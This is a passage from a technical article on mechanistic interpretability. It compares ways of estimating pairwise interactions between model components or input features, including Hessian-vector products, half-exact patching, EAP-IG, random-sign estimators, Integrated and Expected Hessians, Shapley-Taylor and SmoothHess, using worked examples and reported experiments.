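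The last row uses measured run times. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) timed exact patches and HVPs on Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model with 1,152 heads. In batches of 16, 1,600 exact patches took 13.98 seconds, or 0.009 seconds each. Run one at a time, 400 HVPs took 51.77 seconds, or 0.13 seconds each. One HVP therefore took about as long as 15 patches. Some of the gap probably comes from batching, which would speed up HVPs too.

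Their timings on Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with nine billion parameters, suggest that HVPs take a similar amount of compute there. Correcting 256 neurons in one layer with HVPs took about 18.7 seconds, while exact patching of all 14,336 neurons in the layer took 53 to 125 seconds, depending on the task. If each correction used one HVP, an HVP took as long as 8 to 19 patches.

At the Qwen3-8B rates, patching all 662,976 pairs of heads would take about 97 minutes per prompt, while 1,152 HVPs would take about two and a half minutes. If one HVP takes as long as 15 patches, exact patching is faster for up to about 30 components. For example, the 12 heads in one layer of GPT-2 small need 79 exact runs, while 12 HVPs take as long as 180 runs. For GPT-2 small's 36,864 MLP neurons, exact patching would take 679 million joint runs, and even the HVPs would take a lot of compute.

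### Patching one of the two for real

An HVP only uses derivatives at the unpatched run, so its cross terms can be far off for large patches. A *half-exact* estimate costs about the same and takes one of the two patches at full size:

1. Run attribution patching on the original prompt and record the score of every component $j$.
2. Patch component $i$ exactly, rerun the forward and backward passes, and record every score again.
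3. Subtract the original scores from the new ones.

The difference for component $j$ is the amount by which patching $i$ changes the estimated effect of patching $j$, so it is an estimate of $I_{ij}$. In terms of derivatives,

$$\partial_{t_j}F(1,0) - \partial_{t_j}F(0,0) = \int_0^1 H_{ij}(s,0)\,ds.$$

The half-exact estimate is therefore the average of the mixed derivative over one edge of the square of partial patches, along which $i$ varies and $j$ stays fixed. It is also the gradient difference that Pearlmutter started from, with $r = 1$ and $x$ pointing along one component. Rounding is not a problem with such a large step, and the error he wanted to remove is useful here because it contains the effect of patching $i$ fully.

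In the cubic example, the slope for $v$ is $-12$ in the unpatched run and $-3$ once $u$ is patched. The half-exact estimate is the difference, $-3 - (-12) = 9$, compared with 12 for the cross term and 6 for the exact interaction. The remaining error arises because this difference changes as $v$ moves. At the patched value of $v$, the slope is $-3$ if $u$ is unpatched and 0 if $u$ is patched, a difference of 3. The average of 9 and 3 is 6, which is exact. Averaging is exact for any cubic $F$ because the difference between the two slopes changes at a constant rate as $v$ moves.

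The average doesn't help with a scan over all pairs, because it needs a slope from the run with both $i$ and $j$ patched, and that run already gives the exact interaction by subtraction. The single difference at the unpatched value of $j$ needs only $N+1$ forward and backward passes to cover all pairs, or 145 for the heads of GPT-2 small. The forward passes also give the exact effect of patching each component alone. A researcher who already patches every head one at a time can estimate all the interactions by adding a backward pass to each run.

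The half-exact method also handles both patching conventions. For adding, the researcher multiplies the new gradient by the original $\delta_j$. For overwriting, the researcher multiplies it by the difference between $j$'s contrasting value and the value $j$ takes when $i$ is patched. In the linear model, patching $u$ lowers $w$ to 0, which is also its contrasting value, so the new score for $w$ under overwriting is 0. Under adding, the new score is still $-1$. Subtracting the original score of $-1$ gives the correct interactions, which are 1 for overwriting and 0 for adding.

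Every pair gets two half-exact estimates, one from patching $i$ and reading the score of $j$, and one from patching $j$ and reading the score of $i$. If they disagree, at least one is wrong. Agreement is only weak evidence that they are right, since both estimates are 9 in the cubic example. When $i$ is in an earlier layer than $j$, it is probably better to patch $i$ and read the score of $j$, because a late component has less nonlinear computation after it, so its effect is closer to linear. Zhang and Wang's estimates of how fast the Hessian changes in GPT-2 small support this, since they fall from the first layer to the last, although they measured the change only along single-component patches.

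Like an HVP, the half-exact estimate can miss an interaction entirely. On the XOR network it also gives 0 instead of $-2$, because the slope with respect to the second input is zero whether or not the first is patched.

### All components at once

If $x$ is a vector of ones, a single HVP covers every component. Entry $i$ of the product is the *row sum* of component $i$:

$$(Hx)_i = H_{ii} + \sum_{j \ne i} H_{ij}.$$

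The second-order estimate of the effect of patching everything together contains half of each row sum:

$$F(1,\dots,1) - F(0) \approx \sum_i \Big( g_i + \tfrac12 H_{ii} + \tfrac12 \sum_{j\ne i} H_{ij} \Big).$$

The bracket gives component $i$ a total made up of its attribution score, its diagonal correction and half of each of its interactions. These totals divide the estimated joint effect among the components and don't estimate the effect of patching one component alone. In the cubic example, each row sum is 24, so each component's total is $-12 + 12 = 0$, while the exact effect of patching either one alone is $-7$.

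Zhang and Wang define their correction using half the diagonal term, but in an appendix they describe computing it for every component from one global HVP, by reading off each component's part of the product. That part is the row sum, which equals the diagonal term only if the component's interactions with other components add up to zero. One HVP can therefore provide all the row sums or one component's diagonal term, but not all the diagonal terms.

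A common method for finding circuits gives almost the same scores. Edge attribution patching scores each connection between the output of one component and the input of a later one. Its variant with *integrated gradients*, EAP-IG, moves all the components together. As Zhang and Wang describe it, EAP-IG takes $S$ steps from the original activations to the contrasting ones, computes a gradient at each step and averages. Adding up a component's outgoing connections gives it the score

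$$\int_0^1 \partial_{t_i} F(\alpha,\dots,\alpha)\, d\alpha.$$

If $F$ is quadratic, the slope at step $\alpha$ is $g_i + \alpha \sum_j H_{ij}$. Its average over $\alpha$ is $g_i + \tfrac12\sum_j H_{ij}$, which is the attribution score plus half the row sum. This holds only if both calculations use the same patching convention. Zhang and Wang object that EAP-IG mixes interactions into each component's score, but a single global HVP does too.

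The two methods differ when $F$ is not quadratic. In the cubic example, the slope along the joint path is $-12(1-\alpha)^2$ for each component, so each EAP-IG score is the average slope, $-4$. This equals the component's single effect of $-7$ plus half of the interaction of 6. The two scores add up to $-8$, the exact effect of patching both. With fine enough steps, EAP-IG scores always add up to the exact joint effect, whereas the scores from the global HVP add up to a second-order estimate of it, which is 0 here.

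Neither method shows which components interact. A component that has a strong positive interaction with one partner and an equally strong negative one with another gets the same score as a component with no interactions.

### Random signs

There is a way to estimate all the diagonal terms from fewer than $N$ HVPs. Give each component a random sign $z_i$, either $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, compute $Hz$, and multiply entry $i$ by $z_i$:

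$$z_i (Hz)_i = H_{ii} + \sum_{j\ne i} H_{ij}\, z_i z_j.$$

The diagonal term keeps its sign because $z_i^2 = 1$. Each cross term is added or subtracted with equal probability, so the cross terms cancel on average. A draw with all signs equal gives the row sum, which is 24 in the cubic example. A draw with opposite signs gives 0 there, so the average is the correct 12. Hutchinson published this idea in 1989 as a way to estimate the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and Bekas, Kokiopoulou and Saad applied it to the individual entries in 2007.

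*Estimating the Hessian by Back-propagating Curvature* (2012) proposes another estimator and reports that it is very accurate for relatively little computation. Its applications include score matching, a training objective that requires the diagonal of the Hessian.

The interactions determine how noisy the random-sign estimate is. If a researcher averages $R$ draws, the variance of the estimate for component $i$ is

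$$\frac{1}{R}\sum_{j \ne i} H_{ij}^2.$$

Zhang and colleagues measured the noise on the IOI task in Qwen3-8B by dividing the standard deviation of one draw by the size of the diagonal term. The median ratio was 5.8 for 32 heads and 77.2 for all 1,152 heads. The number of draws needed to reduce the noise to the size of the diagonal term is the square of this ratio, about 34 for 32 heads and about 6,000 for 1,152. Computing the diagonal terms exactly takes one HVP per head, or 32 and 1,152 HVPs. On a single prompt, random signs therefore need more HVPs than the exact computation to estimate a typical head's diagonal term, even with noise as large as the term itself.

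Sampling can be worthwhile if the draws are spread over many prompts. Zhang and colleagues used eight draws on each of 50 prompts to learn which heads' effects attribution patching tends to misestimate, then patched those heads exactly on new prompts. They compared this with patching the heads with the largest estimated effects, using the same projected total compute over 10,000 prompts. With 128 exact patches per prompt, their method had 31% less error on factual completion than the alternative on Qwen3-8B and 35% less on Qwen2.5-7B. With 16 patches, it had 17% and 5% more error, respectively.

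The same ratios show how large the interactions are. Pearlmutter thought it reasonable to suppose that the diagonal of the Hessian becomes less dominant as a system grows. In Qwen3-8B the ratio grew about 13-fold between 32 heads and 1,152. Much of this growth comes from adding partners, since the noise combines all of a head's cross terms. If the cross terms had stayed the same size, the ratio would have grown about sixfold. The rest of the growth comes from cross terms that were larger relative to the diagonal in the full set. A ratio of 77.2 with 1,151 partners corresponds to a typical cross term about 2.3 times the size of the diagonal term. The measurement is local and comes from one model and one task, but it suggests that correcting each head's individual effect would still leave out most of the second-order behaviour.

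The variance across draws can also help find interactions. It estimates the sum of a component's squared cross terms, which can't cancel the way signed terms can in a row sum. A few dozen draws should be enough to roughly rank components by total interaction strength. The researcher can then compute one HVP for each of the top components to identify its partners.

### The precedent in pruning

Second derivatives were used similarly in network pruning, which removes weights from a trained network. Removing a weight $w_k$ means patching it to zero, so the patch direction is $-w_k$. At the end of training the gradient of the loss is close to zero, so the first-order estimate of each weight's effect is also close to zero, and the second-order term is the first useful one.

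Optimal Brain Damage (LeCun, Denker and Solla, 1990) kept only the diagonal and scored each weight by $\tfrac12 H_{kk} w_k^2$. Optimal Brain Surgeon (Hassibi and Stork, 1993) used the whole Hessian, including the cross terms, and scored each weight by

$$\frac{w_k^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{kk}}.$$

This estimates the increase in the loss after the remaining weights have adjusted to make up for the missing one. Suppose two weights each have a diagonal term of 1, and their cross term is 0.9. Then $[H^{-1}]_{kk}$ is about 5.3, so removing either weight increases the loss by less than a fifth of what the diagonal alone predicts, because the other weight can compensate for most of the change. Pearlmutter warned that inverting only the diagonal approximates $[H^{-1}]_{kk}$ poorly, and he suggested using HVPs to solve for products with the inverse Hessian instead.

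Later pruning methods applied the same expansion to whole attention heads, with a multiplier for each head that goes from 1 (kept) to 0 (removed). This multiplier corresponds to $1 - t_i$ for a patch that sets the head's output to zero. Patching doesn't change the weights, so it has no counterpart to Optimal Brain Surgeon's adjustment. The metric is also not at a minimum, so the first-order scores still matter.

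### The estimators side by side

Costs are for one prompt and $N$ components. A gradient here means one forward and one backward pass.

| Estimator | What it computes | Cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact pairwise patching | $I_{ij}$ for every pair | $N(N+1)/2 + 1$ forward passes | Interactions among three or more components |
| One HVP per component | All cross terms and diagonal terms at the unpatched run | $N$ HVPs | Curvature that appears only partway through a patch |
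| Half-exact | $I_{ij}$ with $i$ patched fully and $j$ to first order | $N+1$ gradients | Changes in the slope for $j$ as $j$ moves |
| One HVP along all patch directions | Row sums | 1 HVP | Which components interact, and interactions that cancel |
| EAP-IG with $S$ steps | Each component's share of the joint effect of patching everything | $S$ gradients | Single effects, and which components interact |
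| Random signs with $R$ draws | Diagonal terms, on average | $R$ HVPs | Diagonal terms that are small next to the cross terms |

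## What do Integrated Hessians and Expected Hessians measure?

HVPs and half-exact estimates take their derivatives at one or two of the four corner runs, so they can miss curvature that appears only partway through a patch. Integrated Hessians, the method of Janizek and colleagues, integrates second derivatives along the path from one input to another. The results divide the total change in the output among features and pairs of features, and a pair's share usually differs from its interaction $I_{ij}$.

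### Applying Integrated Gradients to itself

The starting point is Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan published in 2017 to score a model's input features, such as pixels or words. The method moves all the features together in a straight line to the input from a *baseline*, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. It averages each feature's slope along the way.

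Let $F(t)$ be the output when each feature $i$ has moved a fraction $t_i$ from its baseline value to its input value. The baseline then plays the part of the original prompt, and the input plays the part of the contrasting prompt. The attribution of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 \partial_{t_i} F(\alpha,\dots,\alpha)\,d\alpha.$$

This is the score that EAP-IG gives a component. By the chain rule, the attributions of all features add up to $F(1,\dots,1) - F(0)$, a property called completeness.

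Janizek and colleagues observed that $\phi_i$ is itself a differentiable function of the input, so Integrated Gradients can also explain $\phi_i$. The attribution of $\phi_i$ to feature $j$, written $\Gamma_{ij}$, is the part of feature $i$'s importance that comes from the value of feature $j$. The derivation takes three steps:

1. Suppose that the input sits only partway along, at fractions $b$. Its attribution for feature $i$ is $\phi_i(b) = b_i \int_0^1 \partial_{t_i}F(\alpha b)\,d\alpha$.
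2. For a different feature $j$, the slope of this attribution with respect to $b_j$ is $b_i \int_0^1 \alpha\, H_{ij}(\alpha b)\,d\alpha$. The factor $\alpha$ appears because moving the endpoint by some amount moves the point at fraction $\alpha$ by only $\alpha$ times as much.
3. Integrated Gradients averages this slope over the points where every entry of $b$ equals $\beta$, as $\beta$ goes from 0 to 1.

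With $H_{ij}(\tau)$ for the mixed derivative when every feature has moved the same fraction $\tau$, the result for a pair is

$$\Gamma_{ij} = \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\, H_{ij}(\alpha\beta)\,d\alpha\,d\beta.$$

For a feature with itself, step 2 has an extra term, because $b_i$ also appears as a factor in front of the integral. The *self-term* is

$$\Gamma_{ii} = \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \partial_{t_i}F(\alpha\beta,\dots,\alpha\beta)\,d\alpha\,d\beta + \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\, H_{ii}(\alpha\beta)\,d\alpha\,d\beta.$$

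The first part of the self-term contains only first derivatives. A linear model therefore has nonzero self-terms, equal to its ordinary attributions, and all its pair terms are zero.

### The weight along the path

The double integral looks like an average over a square, as in the exact formula for $I_{ij}$. But it depends on $\alpha$ and $\beta$ only through their product, so all its points lie on one line. Substituting $\tau = \alpha\beta$ and integrating over $\beta$ from $\tau$ to 1 gives

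$$\Gamma_{ij} = \int_0^1 \tau H_{ij}(\tau)\left(\int_\tau^1 \frac{d\beta}{\beta}\right)d\tau = \int_0^1 (-\tau\ln\tau)\,H_{ij}(\tau)\,d\tau.$$

The weight $-\tau\ln\tau$ is zero at both ends of the path and largest at $\tau = 1/e$, about 37% of the way from the baseline. Its integral is

$$\int_0^1 -\tau\ln\tau\,d\tau = \tfrac14.$$

If the mixed derivative is constant, as it is for any quadratic function, the exact interaction equals $H_{ij}$ and $\Gamma_{ij}$ equals a quarter of it. $\Gamma_{ij}$ and $\Gamma_{ji}$ are equal, so together they account for half of the interaction. The self-term weights the slopes by $-\ln\tau$, which integrates to 1 and is concentrated near the baseline.

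A local estimate uses only the derivative at $\tau = 0$, where Integrated Hessians puts no weight. This is why Integrated Hessians succeeds on the XOR network, which is flat at all four input combinations. When both inputs are on, the output is the same as at the baseline, so Integrated Gradients gives each input a score of 0. In the network that Janizek and colleagues trained, Integrated Hessians gave each of the two pair terms −5.48 and each self-term +5.48.

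A sum over sample points approximates the integral. Janizek and colleagues found that fewer than 300 points were enough for the terms to add up to approximately the right total, and often about 50 were. Each point requires a whole Hessian, or one HVP per component. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, 50 points take 7,200 HVPs. If each HVP is equivalent to four forward passes, that is 28,800 passes, compared with 10,441 for exact patching of every pair. With these figures, Integrated Hessians takes less compute than exact patching only above about 400 components.

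### What the axioms guarantee

Janizek and colleagues justify their method with a set of axioms, conditions that they argue any measure of interactions should meet. Integrated Hessians inherits most of them from Integrated Gradients:

- *Completeness.* All the terms, over all pairs and self-pairs, add up to $F(1,\dots,1)-F(0)$. The terms in row $i$ add up to $\phi_i$.
- *Self-completeness.* If all the pair terms of a feature are zero, its self-term equals its attribution.
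- *Sensitivity.* If the input differs from the baseline in only two features, their self-terms and pair terms account for the whole change in the output, and all other terms are zero.
- *Implementation invariance.* Two networks that compute the same function get the same terms, however different their weights are.
- *Linearity.* The terms of a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sums of their terms.
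- *Symmetry.* $\Gamma_{ij} = \Gamma_{ji}$, and two features that the model treats interchangeably, with equal values in the input and in the baseline, interact in the same way with every other feature.

Completeness gives the terms a scale. It also lets us check the numerical integration, since a large gap between the sum of the terms and the true change means the integration used too few sample points. The Hessian at the input satisfies neither completeness nor sensitivity.

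The axioms do not require $\Gamma_{ij}$ to equal the result of any experiment on features $i$ and $j$. Janizek and colleagues interpret the self-term $\Gamma_{ii}$ as a feature's main effect after subtracting its interactions with all other features. By construction, the self-term equals the feature's attribution minus its pair terms, but it need not equal the effect of changing that feature alone. For example, the two differ for a product of two features.

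### Two features that only work together

Let $f = xy$, with a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an input of $(1,1)$. Changing either feature alone leaves the output at 0, and changing both raises it to 1, so the single effects are zero and the exact interaction is 1.

The mixed derivative is 1 everywhere, so $\Gamma_{xy} = \Gamma_{yx} = \tfrac14$. Each first derivative along the path is $\tau$, so each self-term is $\int_0^1 -\tau\ln\tau\,d\tau$, which is also $\tfrac14$. The self-terms therefore make up half of the product, the same share as the pair terms, although neither feature has any effect on its own.

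The same split occurs in every quadratic function. With $g_i$ for the slope and $H_{ij}$ for the second derivatives at the baseline, the self-term is

$$\Gamma_{ii} = g_i + \tfrac12 H_{ii} + \tfrac14\sum_{j\neq i}H_{ij}.$$

The first two parts are the single effect of $i$, and the last is a quarter of each of its interactions.

Integrated Gradients divides the value of a polynomial term among its variables in proportion to their exponents, and Integrated Hessians applies these shares twice. For $x^2y$, Integrated Gradients gives $x$ two thirds of the value and $y$ one third. As fractions of that value, Integrated Hessians therefore gives $\Gamma_{xx} = \tfrac49$, $\Gamma_{yy} = \tfrac19$ and $\Gamma_{xy} = \Gamma_{yx} = \tfrac29$.

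For the cubic example $(u+v)^3$, with both components at 0 in the baseline and 1 in the input, the exact interaction is 6 and $H_{uv}(\tau) = 12\tau$. Each of the two pair terms is then $12\int_0^1 -\tau^2\ln\tau\,d\tau = \tfrac{12}{9} = \tfrac43$, so the pair receives $\tfrac83$. The table compares the terms with exact patching.

| Function and direction | Exact interaction | Both pair terms | Sum of single effects | Both self-terms |
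|---|---|---|---|---|
| $xy$, from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| $x+y-2xy$ (XOR), from 0 to 1 | −2 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| $(u+v)^3$, from 0 to 1 | 6 | 8/3 | 2 | 16/3 |
| $(u+v)^3$, from 1 to 0 | 6 | 10/3 | −14 | −34/3 |

In every row, the pair terms plus the self-terms equal the exact interaction plus the single effects. Integrated Hessians divides this total differently, so a researcher can't predict a double patch by adding $\Gamma_{ij}$ and $\Gamma_{ji}$ to the two single effects. For the cubic function, this sum would give an output of $4\tfrac23$ instead of 8.

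The last two rows use the same four runs in opposite directions. The exact interaction is 6 in both directions, but the pair terms differ because $-\tau\ln\tau$ gives more weight to the half of the path nearer the baseline. Integrated Gradients doesn't have this asymmetry, since reversing the path only changes the sign of its attributions.

Multiplying $\Gamma_{ij}$ by 4 turns the weighted integral into a weighted average of the mixed derivative, which is a better estimate of $I_{ij}$. In the cubic example, this gives 5.33 in one direction and 6.67 in the other, both far closer to the true value of 6 than the local estimates of 0 and 12.

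This corrected estimate still has two weaknesses. The path covers only the diagonal of the square, where both features have moved by the same fraction, while the exact interaction averages over the whole square. If the mixed derivative is $(s-t)^2$, it is zero on the diagonal, so $\Gamma_{ij}$ is zero, but the exact interaction is $\tfrac16$. The path also moves every other feature at the same time. For $f = xyz$ with a baseline of zero, changing any two features has no effect, so all the exact pairwise interactions are zero. Integrated Hessians gives each of the nine terms $\tfrac19$, so it assigns two thirds of an effect that needs all three features to the three pairs. Janizek and colleagues note that their method does not measure interactions among more than two features, but such interactions still affect its pair terms.

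### Is the Shapley-Taylor index an approximation?

Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe the Shapley-Taylor interaction index of order 2 as an approximation of the Integrated Hessians integral that samples coalitions (sets of features). Their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, classifies attribution methods by their mathematical assumptions.

This family of methods comes from game theory. The Shapley value divides a payoff among players by averaging how much each one adds when they arrive in a random order. The Shapley-Taylor index of order 2 gives each feature the effect it has alone, and each pair its interaction, averaged over the sets of features that can arrive before either of the two. One of its axioms forbids crediting the interaction of a set of features to any smaller set within it.

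With only two features, no other feature can arrive before the pair, so the index can be calculated exactly from the four runs. For $xy$ it gives the pair 1 and each feature 0. For the cubic function it gives the pair 6 and each feature 1. Integrated Hessians gives the same pairs $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac83$. More samples can't close this gap, because the calculation involves no sampling. The two methods also weight the path differently. If each feature arrives at a random time between 0 and 1, the earlier of two features arrives at time $t$ with density $2(1-t)$. This density is highest at the baseline, where Integrated Hessians gives zero weight.

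Sarpong and Commey attribute the relation to a fifth theorem in the Integrated Hessians paper, and cite that paper's first theorem as proof that Integrated Hessians is the only method consistent with the axioms. The paper has only two theorems. One bounds the number of sample points for a smoothed network, and the other shows that a competing method, ArchAttribute, calculates a Shapley value for groups.

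Applying the Shapley value to itself gives a discrete analogue of Integrated Hessians. With two features, it assigns each ordered pair a quarter of the exact interaction. This is $\tfrac14$ for $xy$, the same as Integrated Hessians, and $\tfrac32$ for the cubic function, where Integrated Hessians gives $\tfrac43$.

### Averaging over many baselines

All these numbers depend on the baseline. A feature whose input equals its baseline gets zero attribution, so a black pixel gets no credit when the baseline is a black image, however much the model relies on it. Sarpong and Commey use $f = x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$ as an example. With the baseline $(0,0)$, Integrated Gradients gives each feature $\tfrac12$, but with $(1,0)$ it gives all the credit to $x_2$. Integrated Hessians then gives the pair zero interaction, because $x_1$ doesn't change. Both answers are correct for their baselines, but few kinds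 of data have one natural value for "no information".

*Expected Hessians* average over many baselines instead of choosing one. Let $H^{x'}_{ij}(\tau)$ be the mixed derivative when every feature has moved a fraction $\tau$ of the way from the baseline $x'$ to the input. With $x'$ drawn from a distribution $D$, usually the training data, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the pair term is

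$$\Gamma^{EG}_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_{x',\alpha,\beta}\left[\alpha\beta\, H^{x'}_{ij}(\alpha\beta)\right].$$

The self-term has the same extra first-order part as before. Each sample uses a new baseline and a new point on the path, so averaging over baselines needs no separate loop. The terms add up to the output at the input minus the average output over the baselines.

Janizek and colleagues compared four choices of baseline on simulated data in which pairs of features are multiplied together. Two were single baselines, one with every feature at its minimum and one drawn at random from the features' ranges. The other two averaged over many baselines, drawn either from the same ranges or from the training data. Both averages identified the interactions better than either single baseline, and averaging over the training data worked best.

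Even with averaging, the researcher still has to choose the distribution. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris make that choice explicit in a decomposition that doesn't use derivatives. They split the output into its average over a distribution, a contribution from each input, a contribution from each pair, and so on. A pair's contribution is what remains of the output after subtracting the average and the two individual contributions. They call the version for one specific input the Generalized Wick Product Decomposition (GWPD), and the version for the average input the Generalized Cumulant Product Decomposition (GCPD).

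When the two inputs are independent, the GWPD pair term is the exact interaction averaged over contrasting inputs. When they are correlated, the three methods differ. For $f = xy$ at the point $(x_0,y_0)$, with means $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$ and covariance $C$:

- The exact interaction against the mean baseline is $(x_0-\mu_x)(y_0-\mu_y)$.
- The exact interaction averaged over baselines drawn jointly is $(x_0-\mu_x)(y_0-\mu_y) + C$. The two pair terms of Expected Hessians add up to half of this.
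- The GWPD pair term is $(x_0-\mu_x)(y_0-\mu_y) - C$. It counts only how much more the two values go together than their covariance predicts.

MacLeod and colleagues also suggest a check that takes little compute because it doesn't measure each pair. It compares the effect of ablating a set of components at once to the sum of their individual effects. If the two match, either the components don't interact or their interactions cancel.

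### Networks whose second derivatives are zero

Integrated Hessians would give pair terms of zero for ReLU networks, because the second derivatives of these networks are zero away from their kinks. Many image networks are ReLU networks, but GPT-2 and the other transformers that use GeLU are not. The two remedies both replace the network with a smoother one.

Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU with softplus,

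$$\text{softplus}_\beta(x) = \frac1\beta\ln(1+e^{\beta x}),$$

which approaches ReLU as $\beta$ grows. Take the function $\max(0, s+t-1)$, which has an exact interaction of 1. With $\beta = 10$, the mixed derivative at the baseline is only about 0.0005, but it is 2.5 on the line $s+t=1$, where the kink was. Integrated Hessians crosses this line halfway along the path. As $\beta$ grows, each pair term approaches $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12\ln 2 \approx 0.17$, so the pair receives about 0.35 of the exact 1.

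A smaller $\beta$ spreads the kink out, so a few sample points are enough to detect it. For a one-layer network with $d$ features, Janizek and colleagues prove that the number of points needed for a given accuracy grows at most in proportion to $d\beta^2$. They saw the same trend in random networks with 5 and 10 hidden layers. But a smaller $\beta$ also changes the function more. With $\beta = 10$, the exact interaction in the example falls from 1 to 0.86.

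Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2023) object in *SmoothHess* that softplus smooths each neuron separately, which gives little control over the smoothing of the whole network. They trained a ReLU network to reproduce $Kx_1x_2$, where $K$ is 5, 3, 12 or −10 depending on the quadrant, so the average mixed derivative around the origin is 2.5. The softplus version of the network gave 2.5 only in a narrow range of $\beta$.

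Their alternative, SmoothHess, leaves the network alone and smooths its output. The smoothed output at $x_0$ is the average of $f(x_0+\delta)$ over Gaussian noise $\delta$, and SmoothHess is the Hessian of this average. Averaging the network's own Hessians over the noise would not work, since each of them is zero. *Stein's lemma*, an identity about Gaussian averages, gives the answer from gradients. For independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each feature, the entry for features $i$ and $j$ is

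$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\delta_i\,\partial_j f(x_0+\delta)\big].$$

If the slope for $j$ tends to be higher when the noise raises $i$, the entry is positive. A ReLU network's slope jumps from one linear region to the next, and the formula detects those jumps. The estimate takes four steps:

1. Draw $n$ noise vectors.
2. Calculate the gradient of the network at each noisy input.
3. Multiply each entry of the noise by each entry of the gradient, divide by $\sigma^2$, and average over the draws.
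4. Average the resulting matrix with its transpose, because sampling error makes it slightly asymmetric.

On the four-quadrant network, SmoothHess stayed close to 2.5 at every noise level except the smallest, where it reflected local irregularities in the trained network.

The noise level determines how far from $x_0$ SmoothHess can detect a kink. For $\max(0,s+t-1)$ at the unpatched corner, noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ gives a cross term of 0.21. No noise level gives more than about 0.24, because wider noise also dilutes the kink's contribution. SmoothHess measures curvature around one point, so it is still a local estimate, though of a smoother function.

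SmoothHess and GWPD both average over a distribution, which in GWPD is the researcher's choice. If that distribution is independent Gaussian noise around $x_0$, the GWPD pair term is a function of the noise in two features, $\delta_i$ and $\delta_j$. The SmoothHess entry is the constant $c$ for which $c\,\delta_i\delta_j$ is the best least-squares approximation of this function. For $f = xy$, the approximation is exact and the constant is 1, but the pair term at $x_0$ is zero because the noise there is zero. GWPD measures how much a pair contributes to making one input differ from the average, while SmoothHess measures how the output curves around that input.

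### What the experiments show

Janizek and colleagues tested whether Integrated Hessians finds known interactions. They drew 10 independent features from a normal distribution and made the label a weighted sum of 20 randomly chosen pairs, each passed through the same function. The five functions they tested were $\tanh(x_i+x_j)$, $\cos(x_i+x_j)$, the product, the maximum and the minimum. A three-layer ReLU network learned the label with a correlation above 0.99. They then ranked the interactions with each method, replaced the top-ranked ones in the label with noise one at a time, retrained the network and measured how fast its error grew. The error grows fastest when a method ranks the strongest interactions first.

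Integrated Hessians performed better than the Hessian at the input, ArchDetect (which compares exact runs like those in pairwise patching), and two methods that use the network's structure. They performed about as well as sampled versions of two Shapley-based indices, which take far more compute. The researchers estimated that the Shapley sampling would take 1,000 hours for 500 features and 1,000 inputs.

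An earlier version of the work by Janizek and colleagues also reports that Integrated Hessians had a higher rank correlation with the true interactions than the other methods on two simulated datasets with five features. All of these tests measure ranking, so a method could score well even if it gave every pair only a quarter of its interaction. The labels in these tests also contain interactions only between pairs of features, so no three-feature effects can enter the pair terms.

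As a sanity check, the researchers compared the interactions in a trained network with those in a network with random weights and a network trained on shuffled labels. The rank correlation was 0 in both cases.

The language experiments examine interactions in individual sentences. DistilBERT, a small transformer, classified film reviews as positive or negative with an accuracy of 0.907, compared with 0.82 for a convolutional network trained from scratch. For "this movie was not bad", DistilBERT predicted a positive review with 98.2% confidence, and "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction. The convolutional network predicted a negative review with 97.6% confidence, and most of its interactions were negative, such as the one between "movie" and "bad".

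In "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie", the four adjectives interacted positively with one another. The model was already 99.81% confident that "a bad movie" was negative, and adding the other three adjectives raised this only to 99.84%, so each adjective contributed less when the others were present. An output that flattens in this way produces such interactions between any features that push it in the same direction, whether or not the model processes them together. Some other interactions are hard to explain, such as a negative one between "a" and "good". Janizek and colleagues suggest they may come from gaps in the training data or effects involving more than two words.

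The researchers compared the interactions in the tabular experiments with other evidence. A network trained on 12,362 measurements of how leukaemia cells respond to pairs of drugs had a negative interaction between Venetoclax and Artemisinin. The researchers calculated the real interaction from single-drug measurements that the network was not given. The Integrated Hessians values were higher in samples where the drugs reinforced each other than in samples where they interfered ($p = 2.31\times10^{-4}$). They also trained a heart disease network on data from 238 patients and used Expected Hessians with the training set as baselines. This network had a negative interaction between being female and the number of arteries with calcium deposits, which agrees with the known under-recognition of heart disease in women. On telescope data, the interactions matched a pattern visible in the training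 data, where one measurement helps to identify pulsars only within a certain range of another.

To measure size as well as ranking, Torop and colleagues used the gradient and Hessian of each smoothed network to predict the original network's output at random points within a given distance of an input, and recorded the mean squared error. The table gives the errors for the predicted class's logit within a distance of 1, on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR10).

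| Prediction from | MNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsmoothed gradient | 0.067 | 5.0 |
| Softplus gradient | 0.00039 | 0.52 |
| Softplus gradient and Hessian | 0.000081 | 0.25 |
| SmoothGrad (the gradient averaged over Gaussian noise) | 0.00039 | 0.49 |
| SmoothGrad and SmoothHess | 0.000067 | 0.12 |

SmoothGrad with SmoothHess had the lowest error in all 18 combinations of dataset, output and distance, although the researchers tried only three noise levels for it but more than 100 values of $\beta$ for softplus. Most of the improvement over the unsmoothed gradient came from smoothing the gradient, which cut the CIFAR10 error about tenfold. Adding SmoothHess cut it by another factor of four.

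These perturbations are much smaller than patches. A perturbation of size 1, spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR10 image, changes each by about 0.018. The Hessian helped much less when Torop and colleagues used the same predictions to construct small changes that fool the classifier. On CIFAR10, changes of size 0.4 lowered the accuracy to 15.0% with SmoothHess and 17.0% with SmoothGrad alone. At size 1.0, the accuracy was 4.5% with SmoothHess and 0% with SmoothGrad alone. Torop and colleagues suggest that the network's behaviour over such a large area is too complex for the Hessian term to help.

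### From input features to internal components

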